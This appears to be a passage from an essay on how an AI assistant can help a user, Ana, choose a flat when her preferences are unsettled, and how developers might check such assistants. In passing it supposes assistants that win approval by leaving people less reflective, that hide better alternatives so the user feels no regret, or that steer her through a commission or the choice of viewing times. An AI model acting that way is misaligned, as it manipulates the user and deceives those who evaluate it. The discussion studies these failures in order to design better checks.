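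Asking Ana for her verdict after a month in the flat mostly concerns selection, because the checker has decided to go by her later, more experienced view. Her verdict can show that she was wrong about the damp, but not that she had a view about light when the assistant made its recommendation. It also doesn't test independence, because the assistant could have talked her into liking the flat.

The feed study showed another problem with relying on approval. Both groups wrote their first descriptions in the same way, but people who then did the interview rated the posts from their first feed lower. People who hadn't done the interview had about 1.36 times the odds of giving a higher rating. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted to see. If so, a developer who rewards an assistant for raw approval may be discouraging it from helping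 people think, because people who have thought less are easier to please. Asking each person to compare two results avoids some of this problem, and the interview did well by that measure.

Testing for absence of regret depends on the same choice to trust the later Ana, and an assistant can pass this test even more easily without serving her. She can hardly regret missing a bright flat at the same rent if she never finds out about it, so the assistant could prevent regret by not showing her the alternatives. A checker could show her everything that was available that week and ask again whether she regrets her choice. This would expose the omission, but it might also create a regret she would not otherwise have had.

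None of these four standards adequately tests whether the assistant produced the answer. A developer could test this across many users by randomly showing half of them the sunny flats first and the other half the quiet flats first. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second choose a sunny flat, the order must have determined the choice for at least 40% of users. If both groups choose sunny flats equally often, that is reassuring, although the order might still have swayed equal numbers of people in opposite directions. The experiment can't show whether the order affected Ana, but a gap between the groups would at least give the developer a reason not to treat either group's choices as an answer key.

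### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too loosely, to pay attention to the goals behind them, and to leave people the decisions that are theirs to make. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is close to asking whether Ana would still want flat B after hearing about the assistant's commission.

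OpenAI sets out rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec, which it continually revises. Versions from 2025 told models, roughly, to answer an unclear request with a sensible guess and state their assumptions, but to ask first if a mistake would have serious consequences. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the document. Such tests can have a clear answer key even when the user is undecided, because they check the model's behaviour against OpenAI's rules, not the user's wants.

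The advice to state assumptions works well when Ana has a view that she hasn't mentioned. If the assistant writes "I've assumed you can pay up to 1,000 euros", she can correct the figure. Stating assumptions is riskier when she has no view. "I've assumed you need four hours of sun" gives her a number she can accept without thinking, and everyone may then treat it as her own view.

### Three ways to act before Ana decides

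An assistant can still help Ana when there is no definite answer to what she wants. It could ask her, take only actions that fit every reasonable interpretation of what she wants, or keep her options open.

Asking works best if the assistant gives her something to react to. If it asks "How much sun do you need?", she may make up a number. The assistant could instead arrange for her to spend half an hour at breakfast time in a flat that gets one hour of sun, and half an hour in a similar flat that gets four hours and costs 50 euros more a month. She might then discover that she hates the dark kitchen, or that she would rather have the money. This takes a Saturday morning, which is reasonable for choosing a home but would be excessive for choosing a lamp. The assistant also has to accept "I don't know" as an answer. Popowski's team found that people sometimes answered questions they didn't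 feel strongly about, which can lead a system to give a weak preference too much weight. They recommend letting people mark an answer as tentative and presenting suggestions as provisional.

An assistant that acts only where interpretations agree requires less from Ana. Suppose she cares most about quiet on one interpretation and about light on the other. The side-street building has a damp basement flat and a dry, brighter one on the second floor, equally quiet and at the same rent. The assistant can rule out the basement flat because the second-floor flat is better on either interpretation. It can't choose between the second-floor flat and a sunnier one on the noisy square. But it can take steps that make sense on both interpretations, such as checking the walls for damp, booking viewings of both flats and asking the agent to wait until Monday.

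This method's result depends on which interpretations the assistant lists. If the list leaves out the possibility that Ana cares most about light, every remaining interpretation supports the side-street flat. If it includes every strange possibility, such as Ana liking damp, the assistant can't rule out even the basement. A checker therefore needs to see the list as well as the recommendation. If the agent won't wait until Monday, Ana may have to decide while the interpretations still support different flats.

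Keeping Ana's options open is worthwhile if it is cheap enough. Suppose she can rent the side-street flat for three months at an extra 60 euros a month and then renew at the normal rent, or sign a year's lease and pay 600 euros if she leaves after three months. The short lease costs her an extra 180 euros whether or not she stays, so it is cheaper on average if the chance that she will want to leave is above 30% (180 / 600). This calculation requires an estimate of how likely she is to want to leave, but not of how much she values light.

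The short lease also favours the quiet flat on the side street. While Ana is trying it out, somebody else may rent the flat on the square. Three months is long enough for her to get used to the dark, or to buy curtains and make friends with the neighbours. If she renews, the assistant can't conclude that she preferred the quiet flat all along. It could reduce this problem by arranging a few nights in each flat before she signs anything, though few landlords would agree.

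These methods work better together than separately. The assistant could drop the damp flat, show Ana a quiet flat and a sunny one, look for a lease she can leave cheaply, and let her choose. A checker could mark much of this work without knowing which flat she wants. He could find out whether the assistant told her about the damp, showed her both kinds of flat, accepted "I don't know", and signed only what she had authorised. An assistant could pass every check and still steer her by its choice of viewing times, much as it could by sending her to flat B's neighbourhood during the street festival.
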